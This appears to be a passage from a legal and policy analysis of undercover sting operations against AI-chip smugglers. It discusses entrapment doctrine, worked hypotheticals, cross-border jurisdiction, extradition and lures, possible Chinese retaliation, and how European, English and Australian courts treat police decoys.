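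One mistake was that the agents never called the payment a bribe. They asked for a 20 per cent "commission", which a sales agent would share with the minister. Krakoff and Randell (2012), in *Were the Sting Trials Doomed from the Start*, report that the FBI's informant had advised this wording, and that the government feared the word "bribe" would scare people away. Commissions are normal and legal in that industry, and the law required corrupt intent, so the defence could argue that the men hadn't understood what they were agreeing to. Under FBI guidelines, agents are supposed to make the illegality "reasonably clear" to the people they approach.

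The informant was another problem. He had come to the FBI after his employer reported him, and had a history of bribery, embezzlement, tax evasion and drug crimes. At the second trial, he spent almost a full day of testimony describing his own offences, and six defence lawyers then questioned him for weeks. An FBI agent testified that nobody else could have won the trust of 22 people so quickly. Krakoff and Randell, who represented one of the defendants and so aren't neutral, answer that the government could have pursued fewer people. But the jury foreman was at least as critical, writing in a post quoted in Corporate Crime Reporter's *Justice Department Moves to Drop the Africa Sting FCPA Cases* (2012) that the evidence needed to convict "simply does not exist".

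Krakoff and Randell also question holding the trials in Washington. Agents can often decide where the crucial meetings and deliveries happen, which affects where prosecutors can bring charges. The defendants had sent samples to a warehouse in Virginia, where juries had been friendlier to stings. Choosing a favorable venue is a sound tactic for a prosecutor, but an operation that depends on a friendly jury probably has weak evidence.

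A chip sting could easily repeat the mistake over wording. An agent might offer "flexible documentation" or a "regional solution" and assume that the buyer knows what this means. The buyer's lawyer will say that the phrase meant ordinary help with customs forms. Supnick's blunter method worked better. He told Hsu that the export was illegal, and Hsu went ahead. Some smugglers will no doubt walk away when told this, but the agency probably loses less by missing them than by taking them to trial on ambiguous words.

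The operation also harmed people whom no jury convicted. Marc Morales, an executive whose trial ended in a hung jury, told reporters that he had lost his job because of the case and that it had cost him more money than he had. A defence that succeeds only at trial can't prevent these losses.

### Hemant Lakhani and the missile

The government did much better against Hemant Lakhani, although he never managed to obtain the weapon he had promised. Lakhani was a London trader in rice, textiles and arms. An acquaintance suspected of terrorism put him in touch with Rehman, an American informant. Rehman claimed to represent a Somali terrorist group and asked for shoulder-fired missiles to bring into the United States.

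Lakhani agreed enthusiastically. Over 22 months he made about a dozen trips to Ukraine at his own expense, arranged secret payments through a New York jeweller, and complained that an order for one missile was too small. He kept saying the missile would come soon, but it never did. Eventually the Russian security service noticed him. Russian and American officials built a missile with working electronics and sand where the explosives should have been, and undercover Russian officers sold it to him. He labelled the shipment "dental equipment". Agents arrested him in a hotel room overlooking Newark airport, with the missile on a sofa.

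The jury rejected Lakhani's entrapment defence, and the judge sentenced him to 47 years. On appeal, Ambro found little evidence that Lakhani had dealt in arms illegally before, so his record alone would have been a weak basis for finding predisposition. But he had accepted at once and spent his own money pursuing the deal. The fact that the missile was fake was no defence either, since two of the five charges were for attempts. The government had played both the customer and the supplier, but this didn't violate due process because Lakhani had used his own contacts and methods, whereas in Twigg the informant had provided the expertise.

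One juror later told This American Life's *The Arms Trader* (2005) that she regretted her vote because she thought that if Lakhani couldn't find a missile in 22 months, he never would. The other jurors reportedly believed that he would have succeeded eventually. Ambro had no doubt that Lakhani would have smuggled a real missile if he had met a willing supplier. Ambro may be right, but Posner would also have asked how likely Lakhani was to meet one, which is much less clear. Lakhani had worked in the arms trade, whereas Pickard had not worked in banking, but two governments had to build the missile for Lakhani.

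Chip buyers will find it harder to argue that they were harmless, because a broker whom a decoy turns away can try other dealers. A better argument would be about scale. Someone who had only ever resold a few used processors might say that only the government would have offered them 40 new servers. Agents can avoid that argument by selling roughly what the buyer asks for.

### Three approaches to one trader

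Suppose agents run a small server dealership, and Reed, who sells used office computers in Houston, agrees to buy four H200 servers from them for a customer in Shenzhen. Whether the case survives an entrapment defence depends largely on how the agents and Reed reached that agreement.

In the first version, the agents list servers at the market price of $280,000 each and note that exports to China need a licence. Reed orders four. An entrapment defence would almost certainly fail, since the agents have only offered an ordinary opportunity. But they don't yet have a crime to charge, because Reed can legally buy servers in Texas and keep them there. If Reed says nothing about China, the agents have to find out where the servers are going, perhaps by following them to a forwarder. If an agent repeats the licence rule by phone and Reed says that the customer in Shenzhen will pay extra to avoid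 it, the case looks like Hsu's.

In the second version, Reed has never exported anything. An agent calls to suggest selling servers to China, and Reed refuses. The agent calls every week for two months, brings up Reed's overdue rent, and cuts the price by 40 per cent to $168,000. On the ninth call, Reed accepts. Reed's reluctance is the strongest evidence for the defence, because the Seventh Circuit treats reluctance as the most significant factor in judging predisposition. The repeated calls and the mention of rent are recognised kinds of inducement. A jury would probably get to consider entrapment and might well accept it.

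The discount further strengthens Reed's entrapment defence. Smuggled chips resell for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price, so a server bought for $280,000 might bring a profit of $140,000 to $280,000 before expenses. At the agent's price of $168,000, the profit would be $252,000 to $392,000. The government would be offering Reed a bigger reward than smuggling normally brings, which is what courts mean by a reward beyond the customary one. Agents should therefore charge at least the market price. They lose little by this, because real smugglers expect to pay it.

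Changing one fact can reverse the result. If agents had evidence that Reed had smuggled A100s to China the year before, prosecutors could prove predisposition, and the calls would no longer matter. If Reed had said yes on the first call, the discount alone would be a much weaker basis for the defence. The result also depends on where the case is tried. The Fourth Circuit once held that more than thirty calls from an informant weren't enough to put entrapment before the jury. An agency would be unwise to rely on that, because prosecutors might have to persuade a jury in Chicago with the same recordings.

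In the third version, Reed writes first. Without any hint from the agents, Reed asks for an invoice that names a company in Bangkok and describes the servers as office equipment, and explains that this will keep customs from asking about Shenzhen. This is close to ideal for prosecutors, because Reed proposed the crime, so there is no inducement, and the request for false papers shows that Reed knew the export was illegal. Once Reed pays a deposit and sends a forwarder, prosecutors can charge an attempt. If the forwarder knows the plan and isn't an undercover agent, prosecutors can also charge a conspiracy.

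Even this case could fail if the agent had earlier offered to be "creative" with the paperwork, because the defence would say that the idea came from the government. Agents should therefore record everything from the first contact, including conversations that seem unimportant. If Reed asks for the invoice but never pays or arranges a shipment, the criminal case would be weak because there may be no substantial step and so no attempt, but the agents would still have a valuable lead.

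### Manufactured crime and the choice of targets

Civil-liberties critics object that stings create crimes to punish them. Arresting someone who would never otherwise have broken the law protects nobody, a point Sykes also makes in explaining why the defence exists. Lakhani's case is a fair example, since there would have been no missile and no terrorist customer without the sting.

Defenders of stings reply that some crimes are very hard to detect any other way, because both sides want to keep them secret, and that ordinary people turn such offers down. Judge Easterbrook, dissenting in Mayfield, argued that no law-abiding person would have joined a plan to rob armed guards. That argument is reasonable for armed robbery but weaker for chips, because an illegal server sale looks much like a legal one and has no visible victim. A struggling dealer who would never pick up a gun might well sign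 a misleading form for $200,000. Decoys in the chip trade therefore need to be more restrained than decoys in violent crime.

Agents can arrest fewer otherwise honest people by choosing more carefully whom to approach, as a made-up example shows. Say they contact 1,000 traders, of whom five would smuggle chips anyway. If a persistent and generous offer wins over those five and 2 per cent of the others, the agents arrest about 25 people, about 20 of whom would otherwise have stayed honest. If they instead approach only 50 traders whom dealers have reported for suspicious orders, including four of the five smugglers, the same offer leads them to arrest those four and about one trader who would otherwise have stayed honest.

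Critics also fear that agents will choose targets by ethnicity. Because the export rules single out China, investigators may be tempted to start with traders who have Chinese names or relatives in China. The Justice Department faced the same complaint about its China Initiative, a programme against Chinese economic espionage that critics said treated people of Chinese descent as suspects. The department ended the programme in 2022. It denied bias but accepted that the programme had created a harmful perception of bias.

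The Constitution forbids selective prosecution by race, but defendants can rarely prove it. Under United States v. Armstrong (1996), they generally need evidence that prosecutors spared similar people of another race before they can see the government's files. Courts may examine investigators more closely. In United States v. Davis (2015), which concerned stings like the one against Mayfield, the Seventh Circuit held that agents' choices of target are less protected from inquiry than prosecutors' decisions.

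Officials can reply that the law's restrictions depend on where chips go and where the buyer has its headquarters, so investigators have to look at trade with China. That justifies watching particular shipping routes and companies, but not testing one Houston dealer rather than another because of a surname.

Passive listings and referrals reduce the problem because agents don't pick names from a list. Referrals can still reflect a dealer's prejudices if sales staff find the same order more suspicious when it comes from someone with a Chinese name. BIS could ask dealers to report specific conduct from its list of warning signs, such as a data centre that can't confirm its power supply, and to attach the relevant emails. The agency should also record why agents approached each person, including those who refused. If those who refused were mostly of Chinese descent and agents had little evidence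 against them, a reviewer could notice the pattern before a defence lawyer did.

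## Working in another country: consent, luring, extradition and diplomatic cost

Most chip buyers and brokers are outside the United States. If a broker in Penang emails a decoy dealer in Texas, American law usually applies to the broker's conduct, but American agents usually may not act on it in Malaysia unless Malaysia agrees.

A French steamer, the Lotus, collided with a Turkish ship on the high seas, killing eight people, and Turkey prosecuted the French officer on watch. In 1927, the Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of today's International Court of Justice, found that Turkey had broken no rule of international law. Countries have wide freedom to try people at home for things that happened elsewhere. But the court also held that a country may not exercise its power on another's territory without permission, which can come from a treaty or an established custom.

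### Whether American law applies

The chip controls apply to the goods wherever they are, so a broker can break them without visiting the United States. The link to the United States is clearest when the decoy's servers are in Texas, because the broker is then trying to export them illegally. It is less obvious if an agent claims to have servers in Johor and a Malaysian broker agrees to send them to Shenzhen.

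The most useful ruling on such cases is *United States v. al Kassar* (2011), from the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York. It arose from the sting against the arms dealer Monzer al-Kassar. An informant spent several months winning the trust of one of al-Kassar's associates in Lebanon, and two agents posing as Colombian guerrillas then negotiated with al-Kassar in Spain. The whole sting took place outside the United States, and al-Kassar and his two co-defendants, all foreigners, argued that an American court had no right to try them.

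The court held that there must be a "sufficient nexus", or link, between a defendant and the United States. For a foreigner acting entirely abroad, the link exists if the aim is to harm American citizens or interests. Because the test depends on the conspiracy's aim, it didn't matter where the agents had met the defendants or that no missile would ever have reached a guerrilla. The defendants also objected that the agents had created the link by inventing customers who wanted to kill Americans, but the court replied that the defendants had freely chosen to supply them. The Second Circuit later relied on this ruling against Abdalla, another non-citizen who had acted wholly abroad.

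A chip broker has a better argument than al-Kassar had, because someone who sends servers to an online retailer in Hangzhou doesn't want to hurt any American. Prosecutors would answer that the test also covers threats to American security, which the chip controls exist to prevent. That answer would be strong against a broker who had named a military laboratory as the customer, but weaker against one who supplied the retailer.

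The broker might also claim to have had no fair warning. Al-Kassar lost on this point because supplying missiles to terrorists is "self-evidently criminal", and fair warning only requires a defendant to understand that the conduct could lead to prosecution somewhere. Driving servers across a border is not self-evidently criminal, but an agent can address this by explaining the American rule repeatedly from the start, as Supnick did with Hsu. The agent should also say exactly which chips the servers contain, since the American controls apply to the broker only because of the goods involved.

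### Whether American agents may act there

The Congressional Research Service (2006), which advises Congress, explains that investigators need a host country's acquiescence, consent or, preferably, help to work on its soil. They usually work through a mutual legal assistance treaty, under which one country gathers evidence for another.

If an agent meets a broker in a Penang hotel without telling the Malaysian authorities, Malaysia could respond diplomatically or in court. Oerlemans (2017), in *Investigating cybercrime*, a doctoral thesis at Leiden University, notes that a country can demand an apology, an admission of wrongdoing and a promise to stop. It can also prosecute the foreign agents under its own law.

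In 2002 Russia's security service accused an FBI agent of hacking over a sting two years earlier. The FBI had set up a fake security company in Seattle called Invita and invited two Russian hackers to a job interview. Agents recorded the passwords the men typed, arrested them, and used the passwords to copy files from computers in Russia. American courts convicted both men. Russia had no realistic chance of arresting the agent, but a similar charge in Southeast Asia would be a much bigger problem for an agent who travels there for work.

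Friendly countries object to undercover operations too. The Netherlands disapproved of undercover work by the US Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) on its territory in the 1980s and 1990s. In 2007, according to Oerlemans, the Dutch justice minister formally protested about another such operation and made arrangements with the DEA to prevent a repeat. The diplomatic damage was modest, and the two countries went on cooperating. But selling drugs is a crime in both countries, so the DEA and the Dutch police shared an interest in stopping it. Stings against chip smugglers may lack that shared interest, because sending a server to China often isn't a crime in the other country.

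When investigators ask the host country for permission, more people learn about the operation, and the host may refuse or insist on running it. It's still better to learn the host's position before the agent makes contact. The two sides should agree on who will supervise the agent, who will make the arrest and where any trial will take place, since recordings that an American court would accept may be useless in a local one.

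### An online decoy run from the United States

Many decoy sellers would never need to go abroad. An agent could run a dealership in Texas, for example, and talk to foreign buyers only by email. Lawyers disagree about whether emailing buyers abroad counts as acting on foreign soil.

Oerlemans, taking the Dutch view, argues that an online undercover operation takes effect where the target lives, so investigators need that country's permission or a treaty that allows it, unless they can't reasonably find out where the target is. Once they know, they should request legal assistance.

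A DEA case shows how hard it is to apply this exception. Agents bought drugs from someone who advertised online as "adamsflower", traced him to the Netherlands, and asked Dutch police to arrest him. The Netherlands extradited him in 2014. Critics there accused the Americans of running an undercover operation on Dutch territory without permission. The Dutch justice minister replied that American agents may buy drugs from an anonymous global crime organisation online, even if the seller later turns out to be in the Netherlands. Journalists who had read the court documents reported that the agents already knew where he was.

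The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, an expert group's account of how international law applies online, is more permissive. The essay *Data Extraterritoriality* describes one of its examples, in which police use a false story to get a password for a closed online forum. The experts think police who log in from their own country are acting there, even if the forum's servers are abroad, as long as people in that country are meant to have access. By the same reasoning, an agent in Texas who talks to brokers on a closed trading forum is acting in Texas.

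*Data Extraterritoriality* objects that the law is too unsettled to support such a rule. It also asks whose intention decides where a forum is "meant to be accessible". The manual's example also fits decoys poorly, because it is about reading data. An agent who gets someone in Penang to sign a false certificate affects what happens in Malaysia more directly than one who reads a web page.

The two views would probably treat a chip decoy as follows.

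| What the agent does | *Tallinn Manual* reasoning | Dutch view |
|---|---|---|
| Answers a broker whose location is unknown | Acting at home | Acceptable until the agent can find out the location |
| Answers a broker known to be in Penang | Probably acting at home | Needs Malaysia's permission |
| Hacks into the broker's computer | Acting in Malaysia | Needs Malaysia's permission |
| Flies to Penang to meet the broker | Acting in Malaysia | Needs Malaysia's permission |

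The second row matters most because brokers usually have to say where they want the servers delivered. An agency that fears a leak may decide not to tell Malaysia at that stage. If so, the agency will find it easier to defend using a dealer in Texas who answered an enquiry than an agent who sought out Malaysians and wrote to them first.

### Arrest and trial in the host country

American agents have the least trouble when the host country arrests and tries the broker itself. In *AI chip smuggling into China*, a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Grunewald and Aird (2023) expect a host's response to depend on its relations with the United States and China, how much pressure the US government applies, and whether anyone has broken local law.

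Local law often makes it hard to work in another country. Singapore's government has said that it isn't obliged to enforce other countries' unilateral export controls. But in February 2025 it charged three men with fraud, alleging that they had lied to suppliers about who would use the servers, in transactions worth about $390 million. American agents who want Singapore's help should therefore look for lies told to suppliers as well as unlicensed exports.

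Malaysia has gone further by requiring a permit, since July 2025, to export American AI chips or send them through the country. Its customs service has also seized 30 servers containing $12 million of advanced chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia seizes $12 million worth of advanced AI chips*. Officers suspected that a smuggling network was using Malaysia as a transit hub. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* suggests that the two governments are becoming more active.

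Thailand now has a commercial reason to help the United States catch chip smugglers, because the November licensing rule covers each shipment of high-end processors to the country (Thailand Business News, *Nvidia Scandal Highlights Geopolitical Battle Over AI and Chip Exports*, 2026). A government that wants more data centres could hope that catching smugglers will lead to quicker approvals. It could also resent the rule and be less willing to help.

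Taiwan matters because much of the supply chain is there and the Supermicro defendants allegedly moved servers through the company's Taiwan office. The United States has had a legal assistance agreement with Taiwan since 2002, but the two have no formal diplomatic relations or extradition treaty. A trial in Taiwan is therefore usually the realistic option for a suspect who stays there.

American policy makes all these requests harder. *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), from the London think tank Chatham House, calls that policy "inconsistent and mercurial" and warns that partners can't plan around it. The Trump administration has loosened controls on the H200 and put a 25 per cent tariff on the chip, while Congress has pushed for tighter rules. A Malaysian prosecutor may reasonably doubt that anyone should go to prison for selling China a chip that Nvidia can apply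 to sell there directly.

### Extradition

If the host country won't try the suspect, the United States can request extradition. Most countries extradite only under a treaty, and only if the conduct is a crime in both countries (dual criminality). Many also refuse to hand over their own citizens. China has no extradition treaty with the United States, and the agreement with Hong Kong has been suspended since 2020.

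The best-known dispute about dual criminality in a case of this kind involved Meng Wanzhou, the chief financial officer of the Chinese telecoms company Huawei. Canadian police arrested her at Vancouver airport in December 2018 at the request of the United States, where prosecutors alleged that she had misled the bank HSBC about Huawei's business in Iran. Her lawyers argued that the case was really about American sanctions, which had no equivalent in Canada. In May 2020 a judge in British Columbia rejected the argument, because lying to a bank in this way could be fraud in Canada too.

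Prosecutors could describe many chip cases in the same way, since a front company that signs a false end-user certificate deceives the seller. But a broker who speaks openly about Shenzhen to an agent posing as a crooked dealer hasn't deceived anyone, even though the conversation is excellent evidence of intent. Prosecutors would have weaker evidence of intent but a better basis for a fraud charge if the broker lied to an agent posing as an honest dealer, at least in countries where a lie can be fraud even if nobody believes it. Officials should therefore decide which country they might have to ask for extradition before they choose which kind of dealer the agent will play.

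Extraditing someone on a fraud charge also limits which other charges they can face, because under the rule of specialty prosecutors can normally try an extradited person only for the offences that the other country accepted. If Singapore surrendered a broker for fraud alone, American prosecutors would need Singapore's agreement to add an export charge.

According to the Department of Justice's *International Extradition And Related Matters*, agents and prosecutors may not ask their foreign counterparts to arrest someone for extradition; the request has to go through the department's Office of International Affairs. In urgent cases the office can ask for a provisional arrest, after which the United States has between 30 days and three months, depending on the treaty, to send the full papers. Translation alone can take three weeks. If the papers arrive late, the suspect goes free and the host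 government is embarrassed.

Extradition times vary widely, even among similar cases. Romania handed over al-Kassar's two associates about four months after their arrest in June 2007, while Spain took a year to hand over al-Kassar himself. Thailand took 32 months to surrender Viktor Bout, the Russian arms dealer whom DEA informants had drawn to Bangkok in March 2008.

In August 2009 a Thai court refused to extradite Bout, partly because it regarded the Colombian guerrillas as a political movement and the alleged offence as political. American prosecutors appealed, and in early 2010 they filed new charges, including money laundering, in case the appeal failed. The appeal succeeded that August, but Thai courts had to deal with the new charges first, which delayed the extradition until November. Russia lobbied hard for his release and condemned the extradition.

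Thailand was a treaty partner, and the charges involved killing Americans. An extradition request over export paperwork would probably have less moral force, and China could lobby at least as hard as Russia did. After 32 months the chips might also be out of date, which would make the case look less important.

Extradition doesn't always require an extradition treaty. In June 2020, police in Cabo Verde arrested Alex Saab, a Venezuelan citizen wanted for money laundering, during a stopover there at the request of the United States. The two countries had no extradition treaty, but the United States relied on a United Nations convention against organised crime and eventually secured his extradition, as Law Journal Newsletters (2022) reports. The host country can also deport a foreigner, which may be quicker. But it would ordinarily deport a Chinese citizen to China, so it would have to be willing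 to choose the United States instead.

### Waiting for a trip, or arranging one

Some suspects can be arrested without extradition because they visit the United States, as Karni did when he flew to Denver to ski. Prosecutors can keep the indictment secret and wait for such a trip. They can also ask Interpol, the international police organisation, to circulate a red notice, which asks police around the world to look out for the person. Waiting requires little effort, but it may take years or never work.

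A lure can speed this up. Agents trick a suspect into leaving one country for a place where police can arrest them. The trick can be elaborate, like the invitation that brought Ardebili to Georgia, but the Department of Justice says it can be as simple as a phone call inviting someone to a party in the United States. A decoy seller has an unusually natural excuse to invite a suspect to travel, because a customer about to spend millions of dollars may want to inspect the servers.

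The department treats lures as a diplomatic risk. Some countries regard luring someone off their territory as a violation of their sovereignty or even a crime. Others refuse to extradite a person who was tricked into entering. A prosecutor must therefore consult the Office of International Affairs and get approval from a deputy assistant attorney general in the Criminal Division. The National Security Division has to approve the export charges, so a lure in a chip-smuggling case needs the agreement of both divisions.

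Luring a suspect to the United States involves only one foreign government, that of the country the suspect leaves. Luring the suspect to a third country adds a second, which has to make the arrest and defend the extradition in its own courts. That government should know about the trick in advance, because its judges may release the suspect if they first learn of it from the defence lawyer, and the agents will already have revealed the operation.

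In 2018 the FBI lured Xu Yanjun, a Chinese intelligence officer seeking aircraft-engine secrets, to Belgium by arranging a meeting with an American engineer. Belgian police arrested him in April, and Belgium extradited him in October. An American jury convicted him in 2021, and a judge sentenced him to 20 years. Like Bout, he went home early in a prisoner exchange, in November 2024. The case shows that a small ally may be willing to help against China, though Xu was accused of espionage, whereas a chip broker would usually be accused of breaking a trade rule.

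### Capture without extradition

American courts rarely consider how a defendant was brought before them. In Ker v. Illinois (1886), an American agent seized a man in Peru and brought him back to face trial for theft. In Frisbie v. Collins (1952), a prisoner said that Michigan officers had kidnapped him in Chicago. The Supreme Court let both convictions stand.

United States v. Alvarez-Machain (1992) extended the principle to a country with an extradition treaty. Men working for the DEA had abducted Humberto Alvarez-Machain, a doctor, in Mexico and flown him to Texas. Prosecutors alleged that he had kept a kidnapped DEA agent alive so that others could continue torturing him. The Supreme Court ruled, six to three, that the treaty with Mexico didn't prevent a trial. A lured broker would have an even weaker objection because he boarded the plane voluntarily.

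These rulings show what courts will allow prosecutors to do, but they are a poor guide to policy. Alvarez-Machain's abduction damaged US relations with Mexico and didn't lead to a conviction, because the trial judge acquitted him for lack of evidence. Mexico was furious and tightened its rules for DEA agents. In 1994 the two governments signed a treaty against cross-border abductions, though it never came into force.

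The Justice Department's *Memorandum Opinion for the Attorney General* (1980) concluded that the FBI had no authority to abduct a fugitive abroad without the host country's consent, and that officials who did so might face extradition for kidnapping. The department reversed its view of the FBI's authority in 1989. Prosecutors now need the department's advance approval for any abduction, and it is very hard to imagine a chip smuggling case that would justify one.

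### How China might respond

Grunewald and Aird doubt that stronger enforcement would noticeably affect US-China relations. They think new export controls can do harm, but that catching smugglers is "fair game" between countries and unlikely to cause controversy. One of their reviewers, whom they describe as more expert on China, disagreed that policies matter more than enforcement.

Grunewald and Aird are probably right about the measures they had in mind, such as a chip registry and more inspections, but they weren't discussing stings. Arresting a Texan in Texas for lying on an export form is ordinary policing, and China would have little reason to object. It would have much more reason to object if American agents tricked a Chinese executive into flying to Bangkok.

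China's reaction to Meng's arrest is the main evidence for the reviewer's side. Nine days after the arrest, it detained two Canadians, the former diplomat Michael Kovrig and the businessman Michael Spavor. It later accused them of spying and held them for 1,019 days in all. China denied any connection with Meng, but it released both men in September 2021, within hours of a deal with American prosecutors that let her go home. Prosecutors later dropped the charges against her, so the United States never convicted her.

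Canada bore most of these consequences, although the United States had asked for the arrest. A Southeast Asian government considering whether to arrest a Chinese suspect for Washington will remember this, and may want something in return or prefer to deport the suspect quietly.

Meng's case is extreme because her father founded one of China's most important companies. Most chip brokers are obscure, and Beijing may not want to advertise that its companies depend on them. Xu's arrest seems to have had milder consequences, since no similar detentions of Belgians became public. Two cases are too few to support a rule, but they suggest that the suspect's importance to China's leaders matters at least as much as the method of arrest. Officials should therefore ask diplomats about a target's connections before agents invite the target abroad.

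China also has legal ways to retaliate. Under rules its commerce ministry issued in January 2021, the government can forbid companies to comply with foreign laws that improperly restrict Chinese trade with third countries. The American rule on sending a server from Malaysia to Shenzhen is a plausible example of such a law. The Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of June 2021 goes further by forbidding organisations and individuals to carry out, or help carry out, discriminatory foreign measures against Chinese citizens and companies. Those harmed can sue in Chinese courts.

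These laws put the companies that help with a sting at more risk than the agents who run it. A server maker that lets a decoy use its name could be sued or lose business in China, and its Chinese employees might be held responsible for an operation they knew nothing about. The agency should discuss these risks with the company at the start. A dealer with no staff, sales or suppliers in China would be a safer partner.

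Investigators are unlikely to get help from inside China. A 2018 law forbids people and organisations there to provide evidence for foreign criminal cases without official approval. The government is also unlikely to assist a sting against a Chinese factory's supplier, since it has delayed even agreed inspections of factories. Grunewald and Aird cite a study which found that, between 2005 and 2007, only 35 per cent of American end-use visits in China took place within the agreed 60 days.

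### Borrowed identities

A false flag can harm a country that had nothing to do with the operation. If an FBI agent pretends to work for a Malaysian distributor, the buyer may later blame that distributor or refuse to deal with any Malaysian company. Using a real company's name without its consent does the most harm, because its staff could face lawsuits or threats over a deal they never made. An invented company does less harm, but it can still make the country look like a haven for smugglers.

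Posing as a foreign official is even worse. If an agent played a Malaysian customs officer who would overlook a shipment for $50,000, the recording might convict the buyer. But it would also show publicly that the United States considers Malaysian customs officers easy to bribe, and the agent might have committed a crime in Malaysia by impersonating one. Real customs officers may then be less willing to help when Washington asks.

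In the al-Kassar sting, the DEA supplied a fake government certificate in which Nicaragua appeared to authorise an arms purchase. The United States had suspected al-Kassar of arms trafficking since the 1970s, so the DEA may have thought the diplomatic risk worth taking. Forging a Singaporean or Malaysian permit to catch a chip broker would be harder to justify, because the agency would need those governments' help in later cases.

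The safest cover for an American agent is to pose as a dishonest American. If the cover story needs a Malaysian, the agency could ask Malaysia for one of its officers, who would also know the local language and paperwork better.

### Stings in return

Other countries can copy any method that the United States uses abroad. Oerlemans makes this point about online investigations generally. *Data Extraterritoriality* quotes an American judge, Gerard Lynch, who made a similar point in a case about emails stored in Ireland. He asked how Americans would react if France, Ireland, Saudi Arabia or Russia claimed the right to regulate what Americans do in the United States.

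China is well placed to run similar stings because it has its own export controls, including on rare earths, metals used in powerful magnets. Chinese police could set up a decoy dealer online, offer restricted metals to a magnet maker in Ohio, and record its purchasing manager suggesting a false label. They could then invite the manager to inspect the goods in Bangkok and ask Thailand to make an arrest. The legal argument would be much like the American one, since the goods came from China and Chinese law restricts where they may go.

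The United States would object, with good reason, that a Chinese trial is less fair than an American one. But Thailand might not want to judge between the two, and could refuse both. American officials can reduce this risk by using methods they would tolerate from other countries. They could probably accept Chinese police running a shop in Shanghai and arresting an American who came there to buy smuggled metal. They would be outraged if the police lured the same person out of Ohio with a false job offer, and they should expect Beijing to react the same way if they lured a broker out of Shenzhen.

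## How courts outside the United States treat police decoys

If police in Singapore or Malaysia arrest a broker whom an American decoy has recorded, a local judge may have to decide whether the decoy went too far. American juries mostly consider whether the defendant was already willing to commit the crime. Courts elsewhere tend to examine police conduct more closely, but they disagree about the remedy for misconduct, so a London court could halt a prosecution even if the same recordings could secure a conviction in Singapore.

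### Incitement under the European Convention

The European Court of Human Rights hears complaints against the 46 countries bound by the European Convention on Human Rights. Its leading case on stings began when two plain-clothes Portuguese officers asked a suspected small-time dealer for heroin. The suspect gave them Francisco Teixeira de Castro's name, and they went to his home and said they wanted to buy 20 grams. Teixeira de Castro, who had no criminal record, got the heroin from someone else, and the officers arrested him.

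In *Case of Teixeira de Castro v. Portugal*, decided in 1998, the European Court of Human Rights found by eight votes to one that Teixeira de Castro had been denied a fair trial from the outset. The authorities had no good reason to suspect him of dealing drugs, and nobody claimed that a judge had ordered or supervised the operation. The court found that the officers had incited the offence rather than investigating "in an essentially passive manner".

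Agents can join a crime that is already under way and still be "essentially passive," but they can't start one. In *Sequeira v. Portugal (dec.)* (2003), as reported by Lexploria, two police helpers took part in importing cocaine from Brazil, and the court rejected the defendant's complaint. He had approached one of them about the shipment before that man began working with the police, and the Portuguese courts found that the two men had only kept investigators informed of its progress.

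The seriousness of the crime doesn't excuse incitement. In *Sepil v Turkey* (2013), the European Court of Human Rights accepted undercover work with clear restrictions and safeguards, but held that the public interest can't justify using evidence that the police obtained by inciting a crime. Prosecutors in a chip case probably couldn't justify using such evidence on national security grounds either.

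In *Ramanauskas v. Lithuania* (2008), the European Court of Human Rights held that prosecutors have to disprove incitement unless the defendant's claim is wholly improbable. In *Grba v. Croatia* (2017), which concerned repeated sales of forged euros to an undercover agent, it found that the Croatian courts hadn't properly examined the incitement claim. Agents who keep a deal going to map a network should therefore record why they needed each further transaction. In *Furcht v. Germany* (2014), the court held that a shorter sentence isn't an adequate remedy for incitement, and that the trial court has to exclude the evidence or do something with a similar effect.

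Under these rulings, a case built on a decoy dealer who answers enquiries would be fairly strong, especially if a real dealer had referred the buyer and a judge or prosecutor had approved the plan. A case would be weak if it began with an agent telephoning strangers. Evidence of earlier smuggling that agents found only after the call could save an American prosecution but might not help in Europe, where the police need a good reason for suspicion when they approach someone.

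### Stopping a trial in England

The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, decided two drug cases together in Regina v Looseley (2001). In one, an undercover officer got a telephone number in a pub, rang it and asked for heroin. Looseley agreed at once, and his conviction stood. In the other, officers sold a man cheap cigarettes and repeatedly asked him for heroin. He told them he wasn't into heroin but eventually found some. The trial judge stopped the case, and the Lords agreed with that decision.

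English judges ask whether the police offered no more than an "unexceptional opportunity" to commit the crime, meaning roughly what another customer might have offered. They consider how serious the offence is, how hard it is to investigate otherwise, what grounds the police had for suspicion, and how much pressure they applied. Lord Nicholls said the overall question is whether the police conduct was "so seriously improper as to bring the administration of justice into disrepute". The Singapore High Court quoted this passage in *Law Society of Singapore v Tan Guat Neo Phyllis* (2007).

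In England, a judge can respond to entrapment by ordering a stay, which stops the prosecution. Entrapment is not a defence to the charge, so the jury never has to decide whether the defendant was willing to commit the crime. A defendant's criminal past does not excuse police misconduct, though it may help explain the police's suspicion.

The cigarette case is a useful warning for decoy sellers. Suppose an agent legally sells a struggling dealer gaming cards at an unusually low price, then keeps asking for help getting H200s to Shenzhen. The dealer might agree so as not to lose the supply of cards. An English judge would probably find this very similar to the cigarette case, even if the agent offered the H200s at full price.

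### An illegal import in Australia

John Ridgeway had met a man named Lee in prison and later asked him for heroin. By then Lee was an informer for the Malaysian police. Malaysian and Australian officers arranged for Lee to bring 140 grams into Australia and hand it over. Australian prosecutors charged Ridgeway with possessing an illegally imported drug, although the police had organised the import.

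In Ridgeway v The Queen (1995), the Australian High Court ruled by five to two that the prosecution was not an abuse of process. The majority reasoned that criminal courts exist to try people for crimes, so a genuine prosecution can't misuse them. But the court excluded the evidence of the import, and the charge failed without it. According to the Singapore High Court, it did so only because the authorities had prosecuted selectively and condoned the officers' crime, and because Ridgeway could still face state drug charges that didn't depend on the import.

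The same could happen with servers. If American agents sent real H200s through Penang without the permit Malaysia requires, and Malaysian prosecutors charged a broker over that shipment, the agents would have committed the offence themselves.

Australia's Parliament responded to Ridgeway in 1996 with a law on controlled operations, which it later extended beyond drugs. A senior officer or other authorised official can approve conduct that would otherwise be illegal, and the law protects those who stay within the approval from liability. The official must have reasonable grounds to believe, among other things, that the operation will involve no more unlawful conduct than necessary and is unlikely to induce anyone to commit a crime they wouldn't otherwise have intended. As far as possible, any illegal goods should be under police control when the operation ends.

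A joint operation could adopt these conditions even in a country that has no such law. If the host government approved in writing, in advance, who may move the servers, a defence lawyer could not easily argue that the agents had broken local law. The approval wouldn't protect an agent who pressured a reluctant buyer, since the Australian scheme forbids that too.

### Singapore admits the evidence

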